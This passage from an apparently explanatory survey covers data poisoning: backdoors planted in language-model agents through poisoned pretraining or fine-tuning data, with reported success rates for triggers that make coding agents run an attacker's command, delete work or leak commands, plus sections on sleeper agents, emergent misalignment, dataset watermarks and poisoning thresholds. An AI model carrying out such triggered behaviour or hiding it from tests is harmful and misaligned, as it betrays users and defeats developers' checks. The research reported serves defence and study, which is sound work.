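Rando and Tramèr's success is consistent with the first two explanations. They started from fully pretrained models and poisoned the safety data itself, so no clean safety training came afterwards. However, such training does not always remove a backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that it failed to remove backdoors they had planted by direct fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls these models "sleeper agents".

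An experiment by Hu and colleagues provides some evidence for the third explanation. They used example chats like Zhang and colleagues' to teach models to produce one fixed command. Even a small model can copy a command, and ordinary safety data presumably contains little to discourage this one. But when the trigger was a rare string, the example chats had almost no effect after post-training.

Zhang and colleagues' example chats did make models produce gibberish and repeat their prompts, so the form of the poison cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps example chats create only a weak association with the trigger, which may be enough for simple behaviour but not for a detailed answer that later training also discourages.

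### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Hu and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can only publish text could make a future agent run a command that gives the attacker control of the user's computer. They assumed the attacker knows nothing about the model's design, its post-training or the software around it.

The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then post-trained the models as command-line agents using only clean data, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check. They ran the main experiments three times with different random seeds.

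They used the two triggers described earlier, a natural one (a kind of file path in the victim's own requests) and a planted one (a rare string). They tested each with example chats and with ordinary documents that state the backdoor's rule in prose. The table shows the results for the prose documents after all post-training.

| Model size (parameters) | Natural trigger, at least 1 success in 32 attempts | Natural trigger, single attempt | Planted trigger, at least 1 success in 32 attempts | Planted trigger, single attempt |
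|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor was much weaker right after pretraining, when the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. It emerged during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages hardly changed it. For the largest model with the natural trigger, the 32-attempt figure was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of training.

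Tests of ability did not reveal the attack. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean ones. After post-training, the poisoned models gave exactly the expected command on 11.5% of a set of command-line tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on those tasks, and clean models never produced it at all.

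Success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. But they tested only three sizes, all far smaller than leading commercial models, and results varied widely between runs. With the natural trigger, the middle-sized model's 32-attempt success rate ranged from 24% to 84%.

The gap between the two triggers' results is also hard to interpret. The prompts with the natural trigger were setup jobs, in which downloading and running something can be a normal step. The prompts with the planted trigger were unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloads or installations. Without the planted trigger, the agents produced the command on these prompts in at most 0.06% of attempts. The researchers describe no matching test of setup jobs without the natural trigger, so some of the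 92.7% may be a response to setup jobs in general.

The attack was much weaker with less poison. With the trigger and 32 attempts, the largest model produced the command for 0.8% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.01% and for 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Each figure comes from a single run, which probably explains why the attack did better at the lower rate. In five further runs with 250 documents each, the number Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor, the attack never succeeded.

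### What 32 attempts measure

For each prompt, the researchers generated 32 answers and counted a success if at least one contained the command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The 92.7% success rate is therefore higher than the rate for a single attempt. In one attempt, the largest model obeyed the attacker 50.9% of the time with the natural trigger and 1.8% with the planted one.

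Comparing the two measures also shows how the successes are distributed. If every prompt with the planted trigger had the same 1.8% chance of success, the share with at least one success in 32 attempts would be:

> 1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The actual share was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of prompts. About nine in ten prompts never worked, and the rest worked about once in six attempts. Repeating one request therefore helps the attacker less than the formula implies. But if the trigger appears in 32 different requests, the chance of at least one success could be well above 10.5%, because each new request might be susceptible.

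The measure counts commands the model writes, not computers an attacker takes over. In a sample of these commands, another model judged that 98.5% of those produced with the natural trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the planted trigger would have worked. The software around an agent might still block the command or ask the user to confirm it. Hu and colleagues recommend such checks because they do not require knowing the trigger.

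### Why a stated rule worked better than examples

With example chats instead of prose documents, the largest model's 32-attempt figure fell from 92.7% to 3.2% for the natural trigger and from 10.5% to 0.0% for the planted one.

Suppose the rule is a harmless one: reports for a company's Leeds office need a blue cover. An example chat would show a user asking for a Leeds report and an assistant adding a blue cover. A prose document, such as a staff handbook or a forum reply, might mention the rule. Post-training then uses thousands of clean chats to teach the model how to respond to requests, which may overwrite the response it learned from the example chats. But none of the clean chats contradicts the Leeds rule, so the model may still apply it.

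Poisoning with prose also does not depend on a chat format. The researchers wrote the example chats in 32 formats, none of them the developer's, so the model had to carry the behaviour over to a new format. Slocum and colleagues similarly used synthetic documents to plant beliefs in models, which then applied the written claims in tasks that the documents did not demonstrate.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The tests cannot show whether post-training overwrote the response or the response never carried over to the developer's format. The prose poison also had 50 writing styles and the chat poison 20, and greater variety may itself help a backdoor generalise.

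### Poisoned post-training for coding agents

An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset for others to use in post-training, or a finished model that already contains the backdoor. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, that either can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, measured how well the second route works. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a useful coding agent and then has no control over it. This attacker chooses all the fine-tuning data and the training method, so the poison budgets are not comparable with 0.1% of someone else's pretraining data.

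The researchers tested three harmful actions on models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The first deletes the user's work, violating availability. The second secretly sends the user's commands to the attacker, violating confidentiality. The third opens the computer to remote control, which the researchers class as an integrity violation.

When poisoned examples equalled 25% of the clean ones, the attacks succeeded 33% to 63% of the time on software projects absent from the training data. At 50%, they succeeded 84% to 95% of the time. The researchers also added an extra clean example for each poisoned one, so by their formula the poisoned examples made up about 17% and 25% of the whole training set. On tasks similar to the training data, the attacks succeeded at least 86% of the time even with the smaller amount of poisoned data, so a test on such tasks would overstate how well the backdoor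 generalises.

Fine-tuning made both models worse at coding. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks then raised it to 40.9%, while the attack's success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. On TerminalBench-Lite, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal, the retrained model beat the original, scoring 35.6% against 31.0%, which would give people a reason to download it. The larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there, partly because it ran out of time more often.

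The backdoor also worked with other coding programs, but less reliably. The 4-billion-parameter model carried out the attack in 97% of tests with Claude Code, the program used to make the training data, and in 74% and 37% of tests with two other programs.

A user might notice the attack by reading the model's reasoning. The poisoned examples included reasoning that mentioned the trigger, and without this reasoning the success rate on new projects fell to 1% or less. Syros and colleagues caution that larger models might not need it.

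### Could an attacker aim for a broad change of character?

These attackers each choose a specific behaviour, but emergent misalignment raises the possibility of a much broader goal. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the term for cases in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models also began to give harmful advice in ordinary conversations.

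An attacker could try to cause this deliberately, using poison from only one narrow subject to make the model's answers to ordinary prompts more harmful on average. A reviewer might mistake the poison for careless programming. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger was present, which would hide the change from ordinary tests.

However, the attacker would have little control over what the model did. Someone who wants to steal files would do better with a backdoor made for that purpose, while a broad change might suit someone who wants to discredit a developer and does not care which harmful answers the model gives. Without a trigger, the misbehaviour would probably show up in safety tests. It is also unclear whether a small amount of insecure code in a large clean dataset would have the same effect, because the original experiment fine-tuned the model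 only on insecure code.

Broad misalignment could also be an unwanted side effect of a narrower attack. *Follow the Gradient* cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution for a model to learn, and fits the training data better, than misbehaviour limited to one task. If so, an attacker who only wants a coding agent to write insecure programs may end up with one that also gives alarming answers in conversation, which could lead the developer to find the poisoned data.

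## Poisoning as proof that data was used without permission

The owner of a dataset can use poisoning to find out whether someone trained a model on it without permission. Before publishing the data, the owner adds a mark, a small change that leaves a detectable trace in any model trained on it. The trace should be harmless, so the owner judges success by how strongly it shows that the model was trained on the data.

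That evidence usually takes the form of a p-value. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the marked data. The p-value is the probability of getting a test result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With α for the rate of false accusations that the owner will accept, the goal is:

> choose the marks so that p ≤ α for a model trained on the marked data,
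> while Pr[p ≤ α] ≤ α for any other model,
> and the marks hardly change the model's accuracy

### Radioactive data

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, marked photographs in a way that resembles the radioactive tracers doctors use. Let φ(x) be the list of d features that an image classifier computes for a picture x. The last layer has a list of d weights, w, for each class, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest value of w · φ(x). The method has four steps:

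1. For each class, the owner draws a random direction u in the space of features and keeps it secret.
2. The owner slightly changes the pixels of some images in the class so that their features, as computed by the owner's own network, move in the direction u. The labels stay correct.
3. A developer trains a model on the images. Training builds each w partly out of the features of its class, so w picks up a small component in the direction u.
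4. The owner measures the cosine of the angle between u and the suspect model's w:

> c = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

If the model never trained on the marked images, u is a random direction that has nothing to do with w. Two such directions are almost always close to perpendicular when d is large. The cosine then has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and its square follows a beta distribution with parameters ½ and (d − 1)/2. For an observed cosine τ above zero, the p-value is:

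> Pr[c ≥ τ] = ½ · (1 − I(τ²))

I is the cumulative distribution function of that beta distribution. With 512 features, for example, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.044, so a cosine of 0.15 has a p-value of about 0.0003. The formula holds for any w because the owner chooses u at random.

The owner then combines the p-values of all k classes with Fisher's method. Under the null hypothesis, −2 Σ ln pᵢ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a weak alignment in each can add up to strong evidence.

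A network trained from scratch develops its own features, so the owner cannot compare its weights directly with u. To make them comparable, the owner runs the same clean images through both networks, fits a linear map between their features, and uses it to translate the suspect network's weights.

A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet with 1% of the images marked gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴, with no noticeable change in accuracy. Training used random crops of the images. With central crops only, the p-value was about 0.2, too weak to show that the marked images were used. The researchers suggest that random crops expose the network to many variations of the mark that all point in the same direction. The marks also worked on other types of network, with p-values of about 10⁻⁷ for a ResNet-50 and 0.007 for VGG-16. Two models trained without marked images gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51,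 as expected.

This test needs the model's weights, which companies often keep private. An owner who can see only the model's loss can check whether it is lower on marked images than on clean ones, but this worked only when at least 20% of the training set was marked. An owner can also train a copy to imitate the model's predicted probabilities, then test the copy's weights. This gave a p-value just under 0.001 when 2% of the images were marked.

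### Backdoors as watermarks

Dataset owners can use backdoors to test for unauthorised training without access to the model's weights. In *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020), the owner adds a trigger to some images, gives them all one target label and later checks whether a suspect model responds to the trigger. The paper describes this as harmless because the model works normally on images without the trigger.

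Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, objected that anyone who learns the trigger can make the model output the target label. They gave the triggered images random labels instead. The trained model still misclassifies images with the trigger, but nobody can choose which wrong labels it gives. They also designed a clean-label version.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Domain Watermark* that a watermark that works by causing errors can never be harmless. They search for an unusual style of image that ordinary models mostly misclassify, then make faint changes to the dataset that teach a model to classify it correctly. The owner's evidence is a suspect model's unexpected success on images in that style. Avoiding watermarks that cause errors matters most where mistakes are dangerous, yet the ownership test in *X-Mark* (2026), a watermark for medical images,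 still relies on misclassified images.

Both Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues assume that the owner can see the model's predicted probabilities. In Li and colleagues' test, the owner compares the probability of the correct label with and without the trigger, and accuses the developer if the trigger lowers it by significantly more than a margin τ. The test's weak point is that the owner has to choose τ. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, note that nobody has proved that a model trained without the owner's data stays within the margin.

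A model that was never trained on the owner's data may well react to a trigger. In the BadNets experiments, a yellow square lowered an unpoisoned network's accuracy on traffic signs from 90% to 82%. If the effect exceeds τ, the owner can make the p-value as small as they like by testing more images, even though the model didn't use their data. A domain watermark has a similar problem, since a model trained on more varied pictures from other sources might also handle the unusual style.

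### Random keys instead of triggers

Bouaziz and colleagues avoid the margin by using keys. Each key is an image of random noise paired with a randomly chosen label. The owner uses gradient matching, the method from *Witches' Brew*, to make faint changes to correctly labelled photographs so that a model trained on them gives each noise image its secret label. The noise images never appear in the dataset.

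To test a model, the owner needs only its ten most likely labels for each key. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random label is among the ten with probability 1% if the model is innocent. The number of matches among K keys then follows a binomial distribution:

> p = Pr[at least m matches] = Σ C(K, z) · 0.01ᶻ · 0.99ᴷ⁻ᶻ, summed over z from m to K

With ten keys and changes to 0.1% of ImageNet, models matched an average of 87.5% of the keys without losing accuracy. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ combines results from four separately trained models. For a single suspect model that matches nine keys, the formula gives about 10⁻¹⁷, which is still very strong evidence.

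The researchers generated 20 keys and kept the ten that looked easiest to plant, so the labels are not strictly random. The p-value is exact only if this selection did not favour labels that a model that had not been trained on the data would give anyway.

The method depends on the owner correctly guessing the developer's setup. At most 10% of the keys matched when the owner prepared the images with a ResNet-18 but the developer trained a transformer, a different type of network, and used different data augmentation. The researchers did not test what happens when a developer mixes the marked dataset with others.

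*Winter Soldier* applies the idea to language models. The secret is a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of up to ten random tokens. The owner searches for other texts whose gradients match that of the secret and publishes those, so the secret never appears in the training data. Publishing the prompt and response together was the most effective way to plant the secret, but a developer can block a model from repeating its training text.

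The owner then checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely continuations. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, the chance of this is about 0.04% per token for a model that wasn't trained on the owner's data. In a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and four secrets, each with a five-token response, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵, although the poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The owner must know how the developer's model splits text into tokens, and must train a similar model to make the poison.

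### Marks in text

A simpler mark is a random string. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) add the same secret string to many documents. A website could hide the string from human readers. The owner later compares the model's loss on this string with its loss on many unpublished random strings. The p-value is the share of unpublished strings with a lower loss. The test requires access to the model's token probabilities.

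In small experiments, the evidence grew stronger with longer strings and more documents containing them, though using more than 200 documents added little. The mark was weaker with more training data and stronger in larger models.

Wei and colleagues also tested a much larger model, BLOOM, which is open and has 176 billion parameters. Its training data contains many hashes, the random-looking codes that programs compute from files. Their test reliably detected hashes that occurred at least 90 times, at a false-positive rate of 5%. One long hash was detectable after only 12 occurrences.

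Another tested method replaces letters with characters that look identical but have different codes. Readers can't see the change, but when several owners use this method, they weaken each other's marks because the model adapts to the odd spellings in general.

Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to catch people who copy their maps. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) similarly inserted made-up passages into thousands of public-domain books. These books were part of the three trillion tokens used to train CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. To test whether the model was trained on a passage, they compared its loss on that passage with another model's loss.

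Without traps, existing methods could barely identify which books the model had trained on. Repeating a 100-token trap 1,000 times in a book raised the AUC to 0.75, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Repeating a trap of the same length 100 times gave an AUC of 0.64, and repeating a 25-token trap 1,000 times gave 0.56. Traps that were harder for a language model to predict were easier to detect.

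An AUC of 0.75 is weak evidence about any one book. If the scores of trapped and untrapped passages followed normal distributions of equal width, the test would detect only about 8% of the trapped books at a false-positive rate of 1%. A news publisher with thousands of articles could do better by combining the results of many traps.

Later methods are designed to make text marks less visible or easier to test. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces words with less predictable synonyms. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) uses invisible marks and ranks the published mark against marks the owner never used. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) tests whether a model was fine-tuned on a dataset using only the model's answers, without any probabilities.

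The methods differ most in the access they need and in how well they limit false accusations:

| Method | What the owner inserts | Access needed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | Faint changes that move features in a random direction | Weights, or enough outputs to train a copy | Known from the distribution of the cosine |
| Untargeted backdoor watermark | A trigger, with random labels or clean ones | Predicted probabilities | Depends on the chosen margin |
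| Domain watermark | Faint changes that teach an unusual image style | Predicted probabilities | Depends on how honest models handle that style |
| Data taggants | Faint changes that teach random image–label pairs | Ten most likely labels | Binomial, if the labels are random |
| Secret prompt and response | Optimised text that teaches a random response | 20 most likely tokens | Binomial |
| Random string | One secret string in many documents | Token probabilities | Set by the owner, using unused strings |
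| Copyright trap | A long passage repeated up to 1,000 times | Token probabilities | No bound in the original test |

### One secret among 1,000

Suppose a publisher lists 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, string 412, and hides it in every article. A year later, the publisher measures a suspect model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the model did not train on the articles, nothing connects it to the number 412, and the secret is equally likely to have any rank. Ignoring ties, the chance that it lands among the k lowest is:

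> p = k / 1,000

If the secret ranks first in its list of 1,000, the p-value is 0.001, the smallest possible. If it ranks seventh, the p-value is 0.007, and a rank of 400 is not meaningful evidence that the model was trained on the publisher's data. A p-value below 0.001 requires a longer list or more secrets. If a second secret, drawn separately from its own list of 1,000, also ranks first, the chance of both happening with a model that was not trained on the data is one in a million.

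A model may assign string 412 an unusually high probability for reasons unrelated to the articles. The test is still valid, because the generator had only one chance in 1,000 of picking that string. But the publisher has to account for how many models it tests. If it tests 500 models that weren't trained on the articles, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will rank the secret first.

### Why membership inference cannot do the same

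An owner who published data without marking it could try membership inference, for example by checking whether the model's loss on an article is unusually low. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can never be convincing evidence against a large commercial model.

To show that a loss is suspiciously low, the owner must know what it would have been if the developer had left the article out. In a laboratory, researchers can find out by training more models without it. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model, because they lack the rest of the training data and the training procedure, and it would cost too much anyway. The owner therefore has no sound null distribution and has to find a substitute:

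- **Newer articles.** The owner can compare the article with others published after the model's training data ended. But newer articles mention newer events, so a model may find them harder to predict for that reason alone.
- **Articles from just before and just after the cutoff.** These are more alike, but the official cutoff may be wrong. The developer may also have collected articles from this publisher much earlier, in which case none of the tested articles were in the training data.
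- **Unpublished drafts.** A final version is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model may prefer it without having seen it.

Comparing a published text with its unused drafts has a further problem, even if the author chose between them at random. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter from a hat, with Leo Osborne equally likely. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would still assign higher probability to sentences about Harry Potter, because the books' publication led people to write about him elsewhere on the web. A fair comparison would require a world in which they had written about Leo Osborne instead.

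A random string avoids both problems. The owner knows the string was chosen at random because they chose it, and a meaningless string hidden in a page's code won't appear in reviews. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under these two conditions, the ranking test's false-positive rate is at most k divided by the number of candidates. They add that copyright traps could use the same test, although Meeus and colleagues did not use it.

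Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, show how an accused company could discredit its accuser in court. Membership inference often flags records that closely resemble a training example but were not in the training set, and the company could demonstrate these errors to the judge.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to planted text and to matched control text, and gives thresholds for false-positive rates of 5% and 1%. Those rates are correct only if a model that wasn't trained on the planted text would assign both kinds of text equal probability. Drawing both at random from the same list guarantees this, whereas matching them by hand doesn't.

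Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is that a model reproduces a long passage word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The other is a statistical watermark. A language model slightly favours tokens on a secret "green" list when it generates text, and a model trained on that text picks up some of this preference. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tests this with example answers from Llama 2. The method could help a company find out whether a rival has trained on its chatbot's output.

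### Removing or forging a mark

A developer can remove many marks without looking for them. *Winter Soldier* reports that an ordinary quality filter rejected all of its poisoned texts. Removing duplicates can also erase any mark that relies on repetition. Meeus and colleagues reply that most developers remove only duplicate documents, since searching for repeated passages inside documents takes a lot of computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, but concedes that a determined developer could remove these too.

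Paraphrasing is probably the greater threat. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite web text before training, the rewriting removed gibberish, and it would presumably remove a random string too. The developer could then train a model on the articles without leaving evidence. Image marks have a similar weakness. Sablayrolles and colleagues acknowledge that analysing the features would probably reveal the direction of their mark.

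A failed test therefore does not show that a developer is innocent. The false-positive rate limits how often the test accuses innocent developers, but it doesn't measure how often the test misses guilty ones.

A dishonest accuser can also forge a case by testing 1,000 strings on a model, finding the one with the lowest loss and claiming that it was the secret. The p-value of 0.001 would be meaningless because the accuser chose the string after seeing the results. To rule this out, an honest owner can deposit the list and an encrypted record of the choice with a third party before publishing.

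Even a genuine result shows only that the model trained on text containing the mark. The developer may have got that text from a licensed archive or from another site that copied the article.

### Evidence for a court

Both Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues wrote with lawsuits in mind. *The New York Times*, in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft, relied on ChatGPT's ability to reproduce long parts of the newspaper's articles. Wei and colleagues point out that models cannot reproduce most of the texts they train on, so smaller publishers need another kind of evidence.

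Even if a mark shows that a company trained on a copyrighted work, a court must still decide whether the training was an infringement. In the United States, it may count as fair use. European Union law lets owners opt out of commercial data mining, and there a mark could help to show that a company ignored the opt-out. Marks may be most useful when the owner is deciding whether to sue, because once a lawsuit begins, a court can order the company to disclose its training data.

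The research on marks cites these disputes as a motive but doesn't appear to describe a court ruling or licensing deal that relied on a mark. The closest case to real use is CroissantLLM, a publicly released model, but its developers knew about the traps and helped plant them.

### Is this an attack?

Marking fits the broad definition of data poisoning, since the owner alters training data to change what the trained model does. It also uses the same techniques. Data taggants are in effect a targeted attack whose targets are images of noise, and *Winter Soldier* warns that its method could also plant harmful behaviour.

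Unlike most attacks, a mark is meant to prove that data was used, and it works best when it doesn't make the model any worse. The target distribution consists of secret inputs that ordinary users would never type or upload, so the model's odd response to them harms nobody. Unlearnable examples and Nightshade also protect data owners, but by making the data useless or harmful for training.

Whether it is acceptable to mark a dataset depends largely on who else uses it. A company that trains without permission has little ground to object if its model shows evidence of this. But many marked datasets are free for research, and *HoneyImage* (2025) objects that watermarks based on misclassification can hurt these legitimate users. A university that trains on a dataset marked this way gets a model with a real backdoor, which anyone who discovers the trigger can exploit. An owner who uses random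 keys or strings exposes the university to much less risk, and could tell it that the data contain a mark without revealing the secret.

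## How much poison each goal needs

A language model can learn a random string from a dozen copies, but in the 2022 attack by Lu, Kamath and Yu, poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by only 5.5 points. Much of this gap probably comes from the competition with clean data mentioned earlier, which is weak for a random string but strong for errors on all ordinary inputs.

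### General errors take a constant share

The worst-case bound mentioned earlier comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. If an opponent controls a random share η of the training examples, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a simpler proof that needs only two kinds of input.

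Suppose that 95% of a company's mail is easy to classify and the other 5% consists of copies of one newsletter. The filter has to learn from examples whether the newsletter is spam. The opponent controls 476 of the 10,000 training messages, or 4.76%. Of the 9,524 genuine messages, 5%, or about 476, are copies of the newsletter. The opponent uses all 476 of its messages to submit copies of the newsletter with the wrong label.

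Half the copies are now labelled spam and half legitimate, and the training set would look the same if the true label were the opposite. The algorithm can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, its error rate is 5%. Collecting more mail does not help, because the number of copies the opponent needs grows in proportion to the number of genuine newsletters. With ten million messages, the opponent needs 476,000 copies to match 476,000 genuine newsletters.

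This proves that a certain share is enough for the opponent, but it doesn't rule out that a much smaller share would also be enough. Kearns and Li also showed that learning is still possible when the poisoned share η is below ε/4, where ε is the error target, if the developer has enough data, chooses from a finite set of candidate models that includes a perfect one, and picks the candidate that disagrees with the fewest training examples. For a 5% error target, the minimum share the opponent needs in the worst case is therefore between 1.25% and 4.76% of the data, however large the training set. Finding the best candidate can take an impractical amount of computation, and ordinary neural network training has no such guarantee.

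Random mistakes do much less harm than deliberate ones. Diochnos explains that a learner with enough data can cope with nearly half the labels being flipped at random, because the correct model still disagrees with the fewest examples on average. This fits the earlier finding that neural networks performed almost as well when mislabelled images were as common as clean ones.

Diochnos also distinguishes noise from poisoning. With noise, the opponent can change only examples selected at random, whereas a poisoner can choose which examples to change, up to a limit. In the newsletter example, an attacker who could relabel existing messages would need to change only 250 of the 500 newsletters in a clean set of 10,000, which is 2.5% of the data and about half as much as before.

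### Models that a small budget cannot reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who chooses the exact parameters w that training should produce, such as those of a model that gets everything wrong. Training can settle at w only if the average gradient there is zero. The clean data produce a gradient that pushes the parameters away from w, so the poison has to cancel it. With ρ for the number of poisoned examples per clean one:

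> g_clean(w) + ρ · g_poison(w) = 0

The smallest workable ρ depends on how much a single example can change the model. In least-squares regression, an example far enough from the fitted line can shift it by any amount. Any ρ above zero can therefore be enough if the attacker may use extreme values.

In logistic regression, the attacker needs examples that pull the model towards w, but an example that w already classifies correctly with high confidence has almost no effect on training. Measured along w, the most that one example can contribute is about 0.28. The attacker therefore cannot reach w unless ρ is at least:

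> τ = (w · g_clean(w)) / 0.28

For instance, if w · g_clean(w) is 0.14, the attacker needs one poisoned example for every two clean ones. If it is negative, any amount of poison above zero can work. On a simple artificial dataset, the researchers' attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% only when ρ reached τ.

For neural networks, the researchers could prove only a lower threshold, so they used the two-class formula as an estimate. They chose target parameters that lowered accuracy by 20 to 71 points on several image tasks. The estimated thresholds ranged from 0.98 to 2.48 poisoned images per clean one, so poison would make up about half to 71% of the training data.

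Most attackers do not need exact parameters, however. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the target parameters would lower accuracy by 21.7 points, and the estimated threshold τ for reaching them was 1.29. The attack lowered accuracy by 13.7 points with ρ at 0.03 and by 18.3 points with ρ at 1. The threshold limits which exact model an attacker can produce, but most of the accuracy loss occurred well below it.

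These numbers may also overstate the attack's strength, because the poisoned images could contain pixel values outside the normal range. On MNIST, with ρ at 0.03, keeping pixel values within that range reduced a convolutional network's accuracy loss from 9.6 points to 5.9.

### The lethal dose for one input

A targeted attacker has much less clean data to outweigh. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a rule for how much poison a single input can withstand. Let N be the size of the training set and n the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to predict the input correctly. They conjecture that:

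> the most poison any defence can tolerate for this input ≈ a constant × N/n

The attacker in this rule knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as add them. The intuition is that n random training examples are just enough to learn the right answer. If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average.

Suppose a photo classifier has a million training images. A learner might need 100 random images to recognise a common dog breed, but 100,000 to recognise a rare one, because a smaller sample would contain too few pictures of it. Taking the constant as 1, the lethal dose is 10,000 images for the common breed and 10 for the rare one. With ten million training images, the doses rise to 100,000 and 100, which are the same shares of the data as before, 1% and 0.001%.

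Wang and colleagues proved the rule for several simple problems. In one, the m possible inputs have unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. It needs about m examples to learn a particular label, and the lethal dose is about N/m, which is the number of times each input appears in the training set.

This case also shows why an availability attack needs more poison. With a million examples of 1,000 inputs, about 1,000 poisoned examples can spoil one label. Poison aimed at one input does nothing to the others, so spoiling 500 labels takes about 500,000 poisoned examples. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) raises a related objection to applying the conjecture to general errors, which is that one set of poison may be unable to affect many different inputs at once.

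The conjecture remains unproved for neural networks in general, and it concerns the best possible defence, not ordinary training. One defence that would come close splits the training set into many parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. Each added example can affect only one model. If a million images were split into 10,000 parts of 100, and nearly every model classified the common dog correctly, an attacker would have to corrupt almost 5,000 models to change the vote. Wang and colleagues found that better data augmentation, which lets each model learn from fewer images, doubled the amount of poison this defence could provably tolerate on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a traffic-sign dataset.

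### One picture, or any picture with a patch

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, compared a targeted attack with a backdoor in models trained on pictures and captions collected from the web. These models learn to give matching pictures and captions similar internal representations. In a dataset of three million pairs, three poisoned pairs (0.0001%) were enough to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. The attacker needed 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%) for a backdoor, which made the model misclassify other pictures when the attacker added a small patch to them.

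The hundredfold difference is plausible because the targeted attacker only has to link one known picture to the wrong description, while the backdoor has to override whatever else is in the picture, including subjects the attacker never used in the poison. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out that such a backdoor changes the model's representations, so it can carry over to classifiers that others build on the model.

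Chen and colleagues' face recognition attacks followed the same order, needing five images to target one photograph and 57 to plant a sunglasses trigger that worked on most people. But targeted attacks don't always need less poison. On CIFAR-10, with correct labels throughout, Geiping and colleagues used 500 images to move one target, while Turner and colleagues planted a partly effective backdoor with 75. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in their training methods and in how much they changed each image. Still, it suggests that requiring correct labels can remove the targeted attacker's advantage, since the attacker can no longer simply mislabel the target.

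*PoisonBench* (2024) compares two goals of poisoning a language model's preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. One goal is to insert a chosen name into answers, and the other is to make answers worse in a particular respect, such as helpfulness. The effect grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned data, so it rose smoothly instead of appearing at a threshold. The benchmark does not show which goal needs less poison, because it measures the first by how often the name appears and the second by how far quality scores fall.

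### 250 documents at every model size

The 250-document result comes from an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues. They trained larger models on more clean data but kept the number of poisoned documents fixed.

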